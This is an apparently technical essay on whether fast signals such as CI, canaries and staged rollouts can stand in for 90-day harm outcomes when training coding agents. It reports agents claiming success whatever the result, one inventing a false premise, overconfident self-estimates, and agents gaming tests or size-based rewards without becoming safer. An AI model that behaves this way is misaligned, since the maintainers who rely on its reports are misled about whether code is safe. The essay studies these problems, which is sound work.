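# Fast surrogate signals for slow deployment outcomes in agent training

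## What an agent claims when it says a change is safe to ship

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, run tests and submit the result. It usually finishes with a message to the software's maintainers, in which it often assures them that the change is safe to ship, meaning that releasing it to users will do no harm. People may discover that the assurance was false only weeks or months later, when a service goes down or an accountant finds bad records. Developers who train coding agents want to know the same day, so they rely on fast signals, which are measurements available soon after the agent makes the change, such as automated tests or a trial release to a small share of users. A fast signal used in place of the later outcome is called a surrogate. How much trust a surrogate deserves depends first on what the agent's assurance meant.

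Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer changes the delivery address halfway through an order. An engineer gives the bug report to an agent. The agent finds the faulty function, changes nine lines, adds a test and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits to the shared code that colleagues and automated checks can inspect. It writes, "Fixed the double tax. All tests pass. Safe to ship." If a reviewer agrees, someone merges the pull request, which adds the edits to the shared code, and they go out with the next release. If problems follow, the team can revert the change, which undoes the edits.

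The agent's developer may want to train on this episode. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The developer can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test or release them while training continues. The developer has to know what would have made the agent's last sentence false before rewarding the agent for the tax fix or marking that sentence true or false.

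### A claim that someone could check

As it stands, almost nothing would. A vocabulary standard from three standards bodies, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), has a stricter notion of a claim: a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property will stay within certain limits, with a limit on the uncertainty too, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. The standard leaves out services in continuous operation, so applying it to a live web shop stretches it a little, but the parts carry over well. A testable safe-to-ship claim names the change, the harms that count, the time window, the conditions of use and a probability. For the tax fix it might run:

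> If this commit goes out to all customers in the countries the shop now serves, and order volume is no more than twice last month's, then with probability 0.97 it will cause no wrong tax charge and no checkout outage longer than five minutes in the 90 days after release.

In symbols, let *c* be the change, *H* the list of harms, *T* the window and *K* the conditions. Let *Y* equal 1 if *c* causes any harm in *H* within *T*, and 0 otherwise. The claim is then

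$$P(Y = 0 \mid c, K) = p.$$

The five-minute threshold matters as much as the word "outage". ISO/IEC/IEEE tie an adverse consequence to a specified level of loss. Without a specified level, either every slow page would count against the agent or none would. Engineers disagree about whether *Y* should record incidents, reverts or later corrective fixes, but a claim has to specify what *Y* records.

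If the agent writes only that the tax fix is safe, without saying which harms it means or over what period, engineers can't use the message to settle whether the claim was true. Suppose forty customers get receipts with the wrong currency symbol in the second week, and in the seventh month an auditor finds that the new function rounds some totals down by a cent. One engineer says that either event makes the claim false. Another replies that the receipt error is cosmetic and that nobody vouches for code over seven months.

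A second agent upgrades the library that stores copies of the shop's product pages and reports that the upgrade is safe. It then pushes one more commit, which shortens a time-out. During a November sale, traffic rises sixfold and the site goes down for twenty minutes. The team can't tell whether the claim covered the late commit or the sixfold traffic, because the agent didn't identify the exact change or state any conditions. Even if the team decides that the claim covered both, the agent still gave no probability to check it against. A single failure can't refute a claim of 0.97, since about three such claims in a hundred should fail, but fifteen failures in a hundred would be strong evidence of overconfidence. "Safe" alone might mean 0.9 or 0.999. For a team that ships a thousand changes a year, 0.9 would mean about a hundred harmful releases and 0.999 about one.

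The middle sentence of the first agent's message, "All tests pass", reports something that has already happened, and anyone can check it by opening the log of the test run. "Safe to ship" is a prediction, so no log that exists on the day of the pull request can settle it. The two claims appear side by side in the same confident tone, and a reader can easily take the first as proof of the second.

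Agents' reports are weak evidence even about the present. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent carried out tasks in business-management software by writing code. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was right, mediocre or wrong. In one case it invented the premise that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge and wrote working code based on it. The paper attributes the problem to uneven feedback. A malformed request raises an error at once, but a breach of company policy raises no error until someone runs the task's verifier. Running the agent again does not help much either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) finds that how often coding agents submit any patch (a set of edits) does not track how often the patch passes the project's full test suite. Each model ran five times on each task, and in the worst case an agent returned the same wrong patch every time.

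### When the evidence arrives

Most teams check the agent's claim themselves. Continuous integration (CI) builds and tests each proposed change automatically. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a reference pipeline that runs automated tests on every commit and aims to get changes to customers within a couple of hours. Some teams also send copies of real requests, called shadow traffic, to the new version without using its answers. *Amazon Profiler and AWS CodeGuru Profiler*, an engineer's account of one Amazon service, describes mirrored production traffic in a pre-release environment where some tests ran for hours.

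A canary then exposes the change to some real users. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. According to *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, a team would want to finish a canary in minutes or hours, while an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions) can take days to reach statistical significance.

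A staged rollout takes longer. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes releasing a change in waves, each larger than the last and each starting on a single "box", such as one server. Amazon engineer Clare Liguori described the company's practice in an article that AWS announced in *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020). Graphite, which sells code-review software, quotes Amazon's minimum waiting times as one hour after each one-box stage, twelve hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after each later wave.

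| Evidence | When it arrives | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous integration | Minutes to a couple of hours after the pull request opens | Whether the code builds and passes the checks that someone has written |
| Shadow traffic | Hours, before any user depends on the change | How the new version answers copies of real requests |
| Canary release | Minutes to hours after release begins | Errors, delays and other measures on a small part of production, against the old version |
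| Staged rollout | Hours to days after release begins | The same measures on more users, machines and regions |
| Months after release | Weeks to months | Incidents, reverts, corrective fixes and slow damage to data |

On Amazon's minimum waits, a rollout in six waves would spend 28 hours waiting, 13 for the first wave and three for each of the other five. That is just over one per cent of a 90-day window. If the tax fix breaks the shop's quarterly tax return, the rollout will very likely have finished before the faulty code first runs.

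### Why training cannot wait

Training on the actual outcome would mean waiting the 90 days, which is a very long delay at the pace of training. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model partly on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that users respond within about an hour of a suggested edit and that the company can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that rate, Cursor would release 432 checkpoints before the first 90-day window closed.

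The delay would also damage the data. Jackson and colleagues want training to stay "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the behaviour being evaluated. They warn that training on an older model's behaviour is harder and makes the model more likely to over-optimise, pushing a behaviour past the point where it still serves the objective. They expect feedback to slow down as agents take on longer tasks, though only to a few hours, and they see an advantage in this because the returning user judges a finished piece of work.

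When the final outcome comes quickly, a developer can train an agent's confidence on it directly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small language model attempt household tasks in a text simulator and state at every step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara scored these probabilities against the final result of the attempt, whereas earlier methods had used the correctness of the current step. The scoring used six attempts at each task, which the simulator marked as soon as they finished. The average gap between stated confidence and observed success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The training took 120 rounds, each starting from the model produced by the previous one, so a 90-day wait in every round would have made the run last almost thirty years.

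### How well agents predict their own success

So far, researchers have mostly compared agents' predictions with outcomes that a computer can check immediately. The most detailed study of coding agents is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026). It used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of past changes to real software projects. Solutions in the benchmark change an average of 107 lines across four files. Agents built on three models attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the probability of success.

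This estimate came from three main kinds of assessor. One saw only the task and the untouched code, before any attempt. Another read the finished patch and judged whether it was correct. The third also read the patch, but was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before the attempt | Mean estimate after reading the patch | Mean estimate after hunting for bugs |
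|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

(The "before" and "bugs" columns add the published gaps to the true rates, so rounding may put them a point out.)

Every figure is too high, and the agents overestimated success more often than they underestimated it. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 0.7 or more, while only 11% of those on solved tasks were below 0.3. Having the reviewer look for bugs helped. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that failed an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and gave the fix 25%.

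A fourth method asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through an attempt. Confidence mostly fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Claude's mean estimate ended at 17%, ten points below its true success rate, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that all results show overconfidence.

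Estimates that are too high on average would be easy to correct if they still separated good patches from bad ones. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The assessors scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after reading the patch. They scored slightly higher before the attempt, with less information (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), but with 100 tasks the differences are within the noise. Later results are more encouraging. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports 0.775 to 0.846 on a related benchmark, using estimates drawn from a bank of past attempts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that stated confidence is useful for ranking but consistently higher than the observed success rate.

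Ranking matters more as agents improve. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An agent that gave every patch a 77% chance of passing would have looked far too confident at the start of that period and well calibrated by the end, without getting any better at spotting its own bad patches.

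In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, "success" means that the patch passed the benchmark's tests, which can be wrong. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject correct patches and would make the agents look more overconfident than they were. Others check too little and accept incomplete patches, which would make the agents look less overconfident than they were. In the worst case for the study, 30 of its 100 tasks were broken and the tests for each rejected a correct patch. The true success rates would then rise to 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the ordinary reviewers' estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. Among the bug-hunting reviewers, only Gemini would still be overconfident.

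The design also differs from the pull request in the shop, where the agent vouches for its own work in the conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this difference in *Self-Attribution Bias*. When models rated patches in a fresh conversation, their ratings separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they rated a patch in the same response in which they had written it, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mostly because they rated incorrect patches more leniently. The tasks differ too much to compare these numbers with those of Kaddour and colleagues, but the drop suggests that an agent's final assurance about its own work deserves less trust than a separate reviewer's estimate.

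All of this concerns test results, which are themselves a fast signal. An agent that overrates its chance of passing tests may be overconfident by a different amount about harm after release, or may even be underconfident. Suppose 97 of every 100 changes that pass their tests and ship cause no incident within 90 days. An agent that gives each of them an 80% chance of causing no incident is too pessimistic, even if it also claims an 80% chance of passing tests that it passes a third of the time. In a project whose tests check very little, an agent could predict its test results perfectly and still be badly wrong about incidents. Measuring overconfidence about a 90-day claim requires recording the agent's probability on the day of release and checking on day 90 whether the change caused an incident. Kaddour and colleagues studied attempts that lasted about fifteen minutes at most, and used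 tests to judge whether they succeeded.

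## What counts as the outcome after release

At the end of the period a safe-to-ship claim covers, someone has to decide whether the change did harm. No single record is enough to decide this, but teams have incident reports, the code's edit history and the findings of scanning tools. From such records people have defined at least six outcomes: incidents traced to a change, reverts, corrective fixes, churn, code survival, and security or quality defects found later. The same change can count as harmful by one of these outcomes and harmless by another, which is one reason the 2026 studies of agents' code have conflicting conclusions.

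### Six candidate outcomes

An incident is an event that hurts users or the business, such as an outage or a batch of wrong charges. It is the outcome closest to what was promised for the tax fix, but somebody has to trace it to a change. When the shop's site went down during the November sale, the engineers could blame the shortened time-out, the sixfold traffic or the lack of spare servers, and only the first would count against the agent. Automatic tracing also produces errors. The SZZ method starts from a bug fix and searches the history for the commit (a saved set of edits) that introduced the bug. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research in which switching the algorithm that compares file versions changed SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.

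Reverts are easier to find, because developers usually label them. But a team may revert sound code after a change of plan. If the shop cancels a sale, for example, it will take down the agent's discount banner even though the banner works. Engineers may also fix harmful code with a new patch instead of reverting it, so a search for reverts would miss it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) identified reverts by the wording of later commit messages and acknowledged that this misses silent rewrites. The search covered commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so it could also pick up the revert of somebody else's change to that file.

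A corrective fix is a later commit that repairs a defect. Researchers have to infer a commit's purpose, often from keywords in its message, and they sometimes misclassify routine changes. In the open-source project lingo.dev, a developer restyled 128 lines written by the agent Devin in a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". The edit changed only names, values or formatting in 111 of those lines. Keyword rules count the commit as a defect repair because its title starts with "fix:".

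Churn measures how much code people rewrite soon after it arrives. GitClear, a code-analytics company, counts the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks. Kraishan instead counts later commits to a pull request's most-changed file over 90 days, per 100 lines that the pull request changed. Claude Code scored best, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3 for humans. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for humans, so one follow-up commit adds 0.2 to the score of a typical Claude Code pull request and 1.9 to that of a typical human one. Before dividing by size, the difference between Claude Code and humans was negligible, so most of Claude Code's advantage may come from the size of its pull requests.

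Code survival is the time a line lasts before someone changes or deletes it. Long survival doesn't necessarily mean the code is good. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent's code may survive because developers find it hard to understand and avoid it, or because it never runs in production. Developers also soon change or delete sound code in growing parts of the product. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to predict which agent-edited files someone would later change. A file's size and recent history predicted this better than the words of its code did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.70).

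Which security and quality defects are found later depends on who looks for them. Researchers look for flaws in popular libraries, but the same kind of flaw in a shop's back-office software may go unnoticed for years. Scanning tools check every change the same way, but they raise false alarms. While Kraishan was developing a scanner, its pattern for one kind of file-path flaw matched ordinary import statements and inflated the count about 150-fold until he corrected it. A team can also run a scanner on the day of the merge, which makes its findings a fast signal rather than a late outcome.

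### What happened to agents' code

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin) opened on GitHub. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, used a different dataset that let them follow code into 2026. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, looked only at agents' bug fixes in Python projects.

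| Study | Code followed | Follow-up | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, *Will It Survive?* | 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories | At least 5 months, to December 2025 | Same repository, every pull request counted equally |
| Xia and Miller | Lines added in 182 repositories with sustained agent activity | Up to 13 months, to May 2026 | Same repository, every line counted equally |
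| Kraishan | 26,283 merged pull requests | 90 days | Human pull requests from some of the same repositories, pooled |
| Sawada and colleagues | 508 agent-created and 508 human-created files in 100 repositories | At least 6 months, to January 2026 | Files from the same repositories and period |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents | None: scans just before and after the merge | None |

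None of these studies found that agents' code as a whole changes clearly sooner than human code. The usual statistic is the hazard ratio, which is the rate at which later commits change agents' still-untouched lines divided by the same rate for humans' lines. *Will It Survive?* reports a ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), meaning that an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to change on any given day. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the humans'. The gap appeared only after the first two weeks. Sawada and colleagues found that agent-created files received about half as many commits as human-created ones in their first month. Xia and Miller report a hazard ratio of 1.11, but their interval runs from 0.85 to 1.45, so their data are consistent with a slightly lower rate of change for agents' code as well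 as a much higher one.

The studies disagree about whether agents' or humans' code gets more bug fixes. In Xia and Miller's data, corrective commits changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than humans' lines. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans'. Sawada and colleagues found fewer fixes to agents' code, with 181 bug-fix commits to the agent-created files and 284 to the same number of human-created files.

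Several differences in method could explain this conflict. Sawada and colleagues followed only new files, whether created by an agent or a human, whereas Xia and Miller also followed lines added to existing files. Lines in new files tend to last longer. In the reanalysis by Rahman and colleagues, they changed at a little over half the rate of other lines (hazard ratio 0.57). Sawada and colleagues also left out Codex, because they couldn't tell its commits from developers', and they sorted commits with a classifier whose precision is about 78%.

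*Will It Survive?* found almost no difference in the reasons for later changes. Of the commits that modified agents' code, 35.6% were corrective, compared with 32.5% for human code. These figures are shares of commits, while Xia and Miller's 49% is a difference in rates, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose later commits change 20 of 100 agent lines, 8 of them to fix bugs, and 30 of 100 human lines, 9 of them to fix bugs. Fixes make up a larger share of the changes to the agent's code (40% against 30%), even though fewer of its lines needed fixing.

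Revert rates differ between agents. Kraishan found that teams reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests within 90 days, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of humans'. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Xia and Miller pooled all agents, which would hide a difference like the one between Codex and Devin, and got a hazard ratio of 1.42 for reverts, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.54.

Codex's revert rate may partly reflect which repositories its pull requests came from. Kraishan drew the human pull requests from 810 repositories, which also held 9,750 agent pull requests, but the revert comparison used 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone. At least 8,000 of those must therefore come from repositories without any human pull requests in the comparison. If teams there rarely revert anything, that would lower Codex's revert rate regardless of the quality of its code.

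Security scans of code at the time of merge also give conflicting results. Xia and Miller found 1.14 times as many security warnings per changed line in agents' commits as in humans', and 1.51 times as many severe ones. In Kraishan's data, 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained a suspicious security pattern, against 4.6% of humans'. The two studies used different scanners as well as different measures, and Kraishan's sample ended in July 2025, before most of the period that Xia and Miller covered.

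Cynthia and colleagues can't settle the matter without a human comparison, but they show how much issue counts depend on the amount of code changed. The agents' total quality issues differed widely, but the differences mostly disappeared when issues were counted per thousand changed lines. One pull request accounted for 233 of the 331 issues in Cursor's bug fixes.

### How measurement changes the verdict

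In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed the code from *Will It Survive?* to test how much their own analytical choices had determined the result. They ran 88 versions of the survival analysis, half comparing human code with Devin's and half comparing it with code from the other four agents, which work under closer human supervision.

Devin's result depends largely on one pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Those lines make up 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the data, and later commits changed only 4.8% of Devin's lines in that project. Devin's hazard ratio against human code is 0.90 when every line counts equally, 1.19 when every pull request does, and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines does. Without the pdfme pull request, the line-weighted ratio rises to 1.42. Each way of counting can be right, depending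 on whether the question is about lines or contributions.

Large human contributions can distort a comparison just as badly. Repositories often store files that were generated by a tool or copied from elsewhere, and rebuilding such a file replaces all its lines at once. Later commits changed 46.5% of human lines when these files were included and 25.0% when they were not. Most of the affected lines were in one bundled file, and excluding them moved the hazard ratios for both groups of agents from just under 0.4 to about 0.9.

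The number of lines also makes the results look more precise than they are. One commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, so 644,177 lines (the count after a further clean-up) hold far less information than the same number of independent observations. For Devin, treating the lines as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow. With that assumption, Devin's code changed sooner than human code from all repositories in 15 of 22 analyses. That number fell to three when the calculation allowed for lines from the same repository changing together, about as many as Rahman and colleagues got by shuffling the labels at random.

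A comparison across repositories partly reflects differences between the projects. Devin appeared in only 31 of the 215 repositories, and those 31 had a median of nine contributors, compared with four in the rest. Within those 31, none of the 22 analyses detected a difference between Devin's code and human code. This is weak evidence that the two are alike, because with so few projects the analyses could detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. The direction of the difference also varied between individual projects. In wandb/weave, later commits changed 17.2% of the lines from supervised agents and 93.2% of the human lines, while in lyqht/mini-qr they changed 73.3% of the agent lines and 1.3% of the human lines.

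Pooling the agents also hides differences between them. The five agents together had a hazard ratio of 0.92 when compared with humans within repositories, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Copilot alone had a ratio of 0.65, with an interval that excluded 1, and no other agent differed clearly from humans. The estimates for agents with little data are close to meaningless. Cursor's 44 pull requests gave a ratio of 1.81 in the first study, which weighted pull requests equally, and 0.38 in the second, which weighted lines equally and tracked them differently.

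The finding about repairs also changed when Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. The hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when keyword rules took priority in labelling the commits and 1.37 when language models labelled them. Neither result was statistically significant. The keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while the language models agreed with them about as well as two people agreed with each other (around 0.7). The poor agreement casts more doubt on the 0.68 than on Xia and Miller's result, since their own classifier reached 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits. Their 49% figure still needs confirmation on other data.

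Code from the four supervised agents, most of it Copilot's, lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and a shorter time in one. There was no difference in the other 19.

### What the repositories cannot show

Even a perfectly measured difference between agents and humans wouldn't show how an agent would handle a human's task, because the work wasn't assigned at random. In *Will It Survive?*, fixes made up 41.3% of the supervised agents' pull requests and 35.0% of the humans', while new features made up 47.3% of Devin's and 39.5% of the humans'. Comparing only pull requests of the same broad type in the same repository barely changed the result for the supervised agents. But "fix" covers both a misspelt label and a fault in the payment system, and developers may well keep fixes like the payment one for themselves.

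Timing is similarly confounded with authorship. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for the supervised agents' pull requests and 9 April for humans'. When Rahman and colleagues compared code merged into the same repository in the same month, the supervised agents' advantage shrank to almost nothing (0.96), though the interval of 0.74 to 1.24 doesn't rule out a real advantage.

All these studies also begin after maintainers have decided what to merge. In Kraishan's sample, maintainers had merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of humans' and only 43% of Copilot's. Copilot's pull requests also received more human reviews than any other agent's, so some of the long survival of Copilot's code may be due to the reviewers. Suppose two agents, each reviewed by a different team, submit 100 changes each, of which 20 are harmful. The first agent's reviewers reject 15 of the harmful changes and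 the second's reject 5. Among merged changes, the first agent's harm rate is 5 in 85, or about 6%, and the second's is 15 in 95, or about 16%, although the agents are equally good.

Xia and Miller found a pattern consistent with this. For each additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, the rate of change in agents' code relative to human code tended to be about 6% higher. They couldn't observe how good the reviews were, and careful projects may differ from careless ones in many other ways.

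The labels "agent" and "human" are also imprecise. *Will It Survive?* audited 325 agent pull requests and found that 22% contained substantial work by both an agent and a person. In the reanalysis, an estimated 5.5% of the pull requests labeled human showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or its description.

These gaps matter more in training than in a survey of past work. A training run may produce dozens of attempts at one task, and a team would merge at most one of them. The rest have no incidents, reverts or survival times to measure, and the merged attempt is hardly typical.

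### Choosing the outcome before judging the signal

To test whether a fast signal predicts harm, a developer must first choose and defend a measure of harm. The agent's claim about the tax fix covered wrong charges and long outages over 90 days. Each row below describes one possible event in that period, then the verdict under each outcome measure.

| What happens | Incident | Revert | Corrective fix | Survival |
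|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new code overcharges customers, and an engineer patches it within the hour | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| The shop buys tax software and reverts the change | No harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| A colleague reformats the lines and labels the commit "fix" | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| The new code undercharges tax by a cent, and nobody notices | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |

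Only the first and last cases break the agent's promise, and no column classifies all four cases correctly. The incidents column comes closest, but none of the six studies counted incidents. They relied on public repositories, which contain code and its history but not the incident reports of the companies that run it. A company that trains an agent on its own services can link incident reports to code changes, though someone still has to trace each incident to a change and search for harm that nobody reported.

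To defend the choice of outcome, a developer can read a sample of changes that it marks as harmful and another that it marks as safe, and count the mistakes. Since the agent signs off on a whole change, each change should count once, however many lines it has. The developer should also check whether the result depends on one huge pull request or one repository before comparing any signal with it.

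A poor fast signal can look good if nobody verifies the outcome labels. Suppose an automatic style check flags an agent's pull request, the team merges it anyway, and a colleague later tidies the code in a commit labelled "fix". If corrective fixes are identified by keyword, this commit counts as one, and the style check will seem to have predicted a defect.

Errors in the recorded outcome can also make a good signal look bad. Some researchers track a line of code by its line number, so they record a line as modified when it has only moved down the file. Rahman and colleagues estimated from a hand-checked sample that only 35.9% of the modifications recorded this way were real. A fast signal that predicted every real modification and raised no false alarms would therefore appear to miss almost two thirds of the recorded modifications.

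## When an early signal can stand for a late outcome

Suppose the developer has chosen an outcome, checked the labels by hand, and knows which of the current agent's changes from last year did harm within 90 days. A new version of the agent is ready to replace it and passes CI more often, but its 90-day outcomes don't exist yet. The old records show that changes that pass CI do less harm than changes that fail. This isn't enough to show that the new version writes safer code. Medical statisticians have spent nearly forty years working out what else has to be true before an early signal can support that kind of conclusion.

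### Correlation, prediction and improvement

The old records show a correlation between passing CI and being safe. Judging the new version by its CI results requires predicting that its passing changes are as safe as the old version's, even though nobody has seen the new version's outcomes. Using CI as a training reward requires assuming that training an agent to pass CI more often also makes it do less harm.

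The size of a change can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Small pull requests may well cause fewer incidents than large ones when an agent divides up its work in the usual way. But an agent rewarded for small pull requests can split one 500-line change into ten 50-line changes. Each looks safer because it is smaller, but customers get the same code. A signal can also be useful for comparing agents even if it is a poor guide to single changes. A canary's error count may be too noisy to identify individual harmful changes, but its average over a thousand changes may show quite reliably which of two agents is safer.

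The following invented figures show what can go wrong with CI. Every change ships, including those that fail.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass CI | 80% | 95% |
| Safe, among changes that pass | 95% | 88% |
| Safe, among changes that fail and ship anyway | 60% | 60% |
| Safe overall | 88.0% | 86.6% |

The old agent's overall safety rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.880, and the new agent's is 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.866. A developer who combined the new pass rate with the old agent's safety rates would have expected 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9325, a gain of 5.25 percentage points. The overall rate instead fell by 1.4 points, even though passing CI is associated with a higher safety rate for both agents.

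A higher CI pass rate can leave overall safety unchanged even if the new agent's changes are no less safe than the old agent's. Suppose both agents get the same 100 tasks and differ only on 15 where the old agent failed CI. If the new agent gets those 15 changes through CI without making them any safer, nine of them are safe, the same 60% as before. Its passed changes then include 85 safe ones out of 95, or 89.5%, and overall safety stays at 88% despite the 15-point rise in pass rate. The table's figure for passed changes is slightly lower, at 88%, as it would be if the agent introduced a new fault in one or two of the 15 while getting the tests to pass.

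### Prentice's criteria

Doctors had the same problem with trials that took years to count deaths, and they wanted to compare treatments on something they could measure sooner, such as tumour size. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the resulting criteria as four conditions. For a choice between two agents, they are:

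1. The choice of agent affects the outcome.
2. The choice of agent affects the signal.
3. The signal is informative about the outcome.
4. Among changes with the same signal, the choice of agent makes no further difference to the outcome.

The two agents in the table meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. Failed changes from the two agents are equally safe, but passed changes from one agent are safer than those from the other.

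The fourth condition is the important one, and it has a compact form. Let *T* be 0 for a change by the old agent and 1 for a change by the new one. *S* is the fast signal, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *X* stands for facts that were already true before the agent started, such as the repository and the type of task. Let *Y* now be 1 if the change does no harm within its window and 0 if it does, so that higher is better (the reverse of the coding used for the tax-fix claim). The surrogacy condition, in the version for averages that Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, uses, is

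$$E[Y \mid T, S, X] = E[Y \mid S, X].$$

*E* is the average over all changes that have the values after the bar. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the share of those changes that are safe. The left side is 0.95 for the old agent's passed changes and 0.88 for the new agent's, but the right side must be the same for both.

Including *X* makes the condition easier to meet, because the agents have to match only within a group, such as payment fixes in one repository. The size of the finished change doesn't belong in *X*, since the agent determines it, but it can go into *S*, which may hold many signals.

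When the signal has more than two values, meeting all four conditions guarantees less than it seems to. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed data for 1,000 imaginary patients with a three-level surrogate. The treatment moved many patients out of the middle level, half up and half down, so the surrogate changed a great deal. But the outcome rate was 56% with or without the treatment. An agent that turned mediocre changes into equal numbers of good and bad ones would produce the same pattern.

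The fourth condition is also hard to test, because the evidence has to show that there is no difference. Buyse and Molenberghs used a trial of interferon in an eye disease, with early loss of sight as the surrogate for greater loss one year after starting treatment. Of the patients without early loss, 22.5% of those on interferon and 13.8% of those on placebo went on to have the greater loss. That gap is wider than the seven points that reversed the result for the two agents, but with only 105 such patients it could easily be due to chance, and Buyse and Molenberghs counted the condition as met.

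Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to be one for cholesterol drugs, which work by another route. Similarly, a CI suite that correctly ranks two prompts for one model might mislead a developer comparing two models. Prentice called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates because each must have exactly the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment compared.

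### The surrogate paradox

The new agent improved its CI results, and passing CI was associated with safety for both agents, but overall safety fell. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, warns that even a strong positive correlation between surrogate and outcome can't rule it out. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes a case in which the treatment does harm even though improving the surrogate causes the outcome to improve on average.

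*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that VanderWeele suggested asking about a surrogate. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate? Could a common cause explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? All three are concerns with a new agent.

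A treatment can have a **direct effect** on the outcome, through what Prentice called pathways that bypass the surrogate. A cancer drug, for example, can shrink a tumour and still kill the patient through its toxicity. An agent might write a database query that passes every test but slows down as the shop's order table grows. If a bypass explains the whole discrepancy between the two agents, the higher pass rate added 5.25 points of safety and the bypass removed 6.65, for a net loss of 1.4. Adding signals to *S* can help. A load test on a full-size order table would catch the slow query, so its effect would no longer bypass *S*.

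**Confounding.** A common cause can break the surrogacy condition even under full mediation, which means that the agent affects the outcome only through the signal. Chen shows this with two equations:

$$S = T + U, \qquad Y = S + U.$$

Suppose *S* is a score for CI results, *Y* is a score for safety over 90 days, and *U*, which nobody recorded, is how clearly the maintainers described the task. A clear description raises the CI score and also makes the change safer in ways CI doesn't measure. The developer assigns tasks to the two agents at random, so neither gets clearer descriptions on average.

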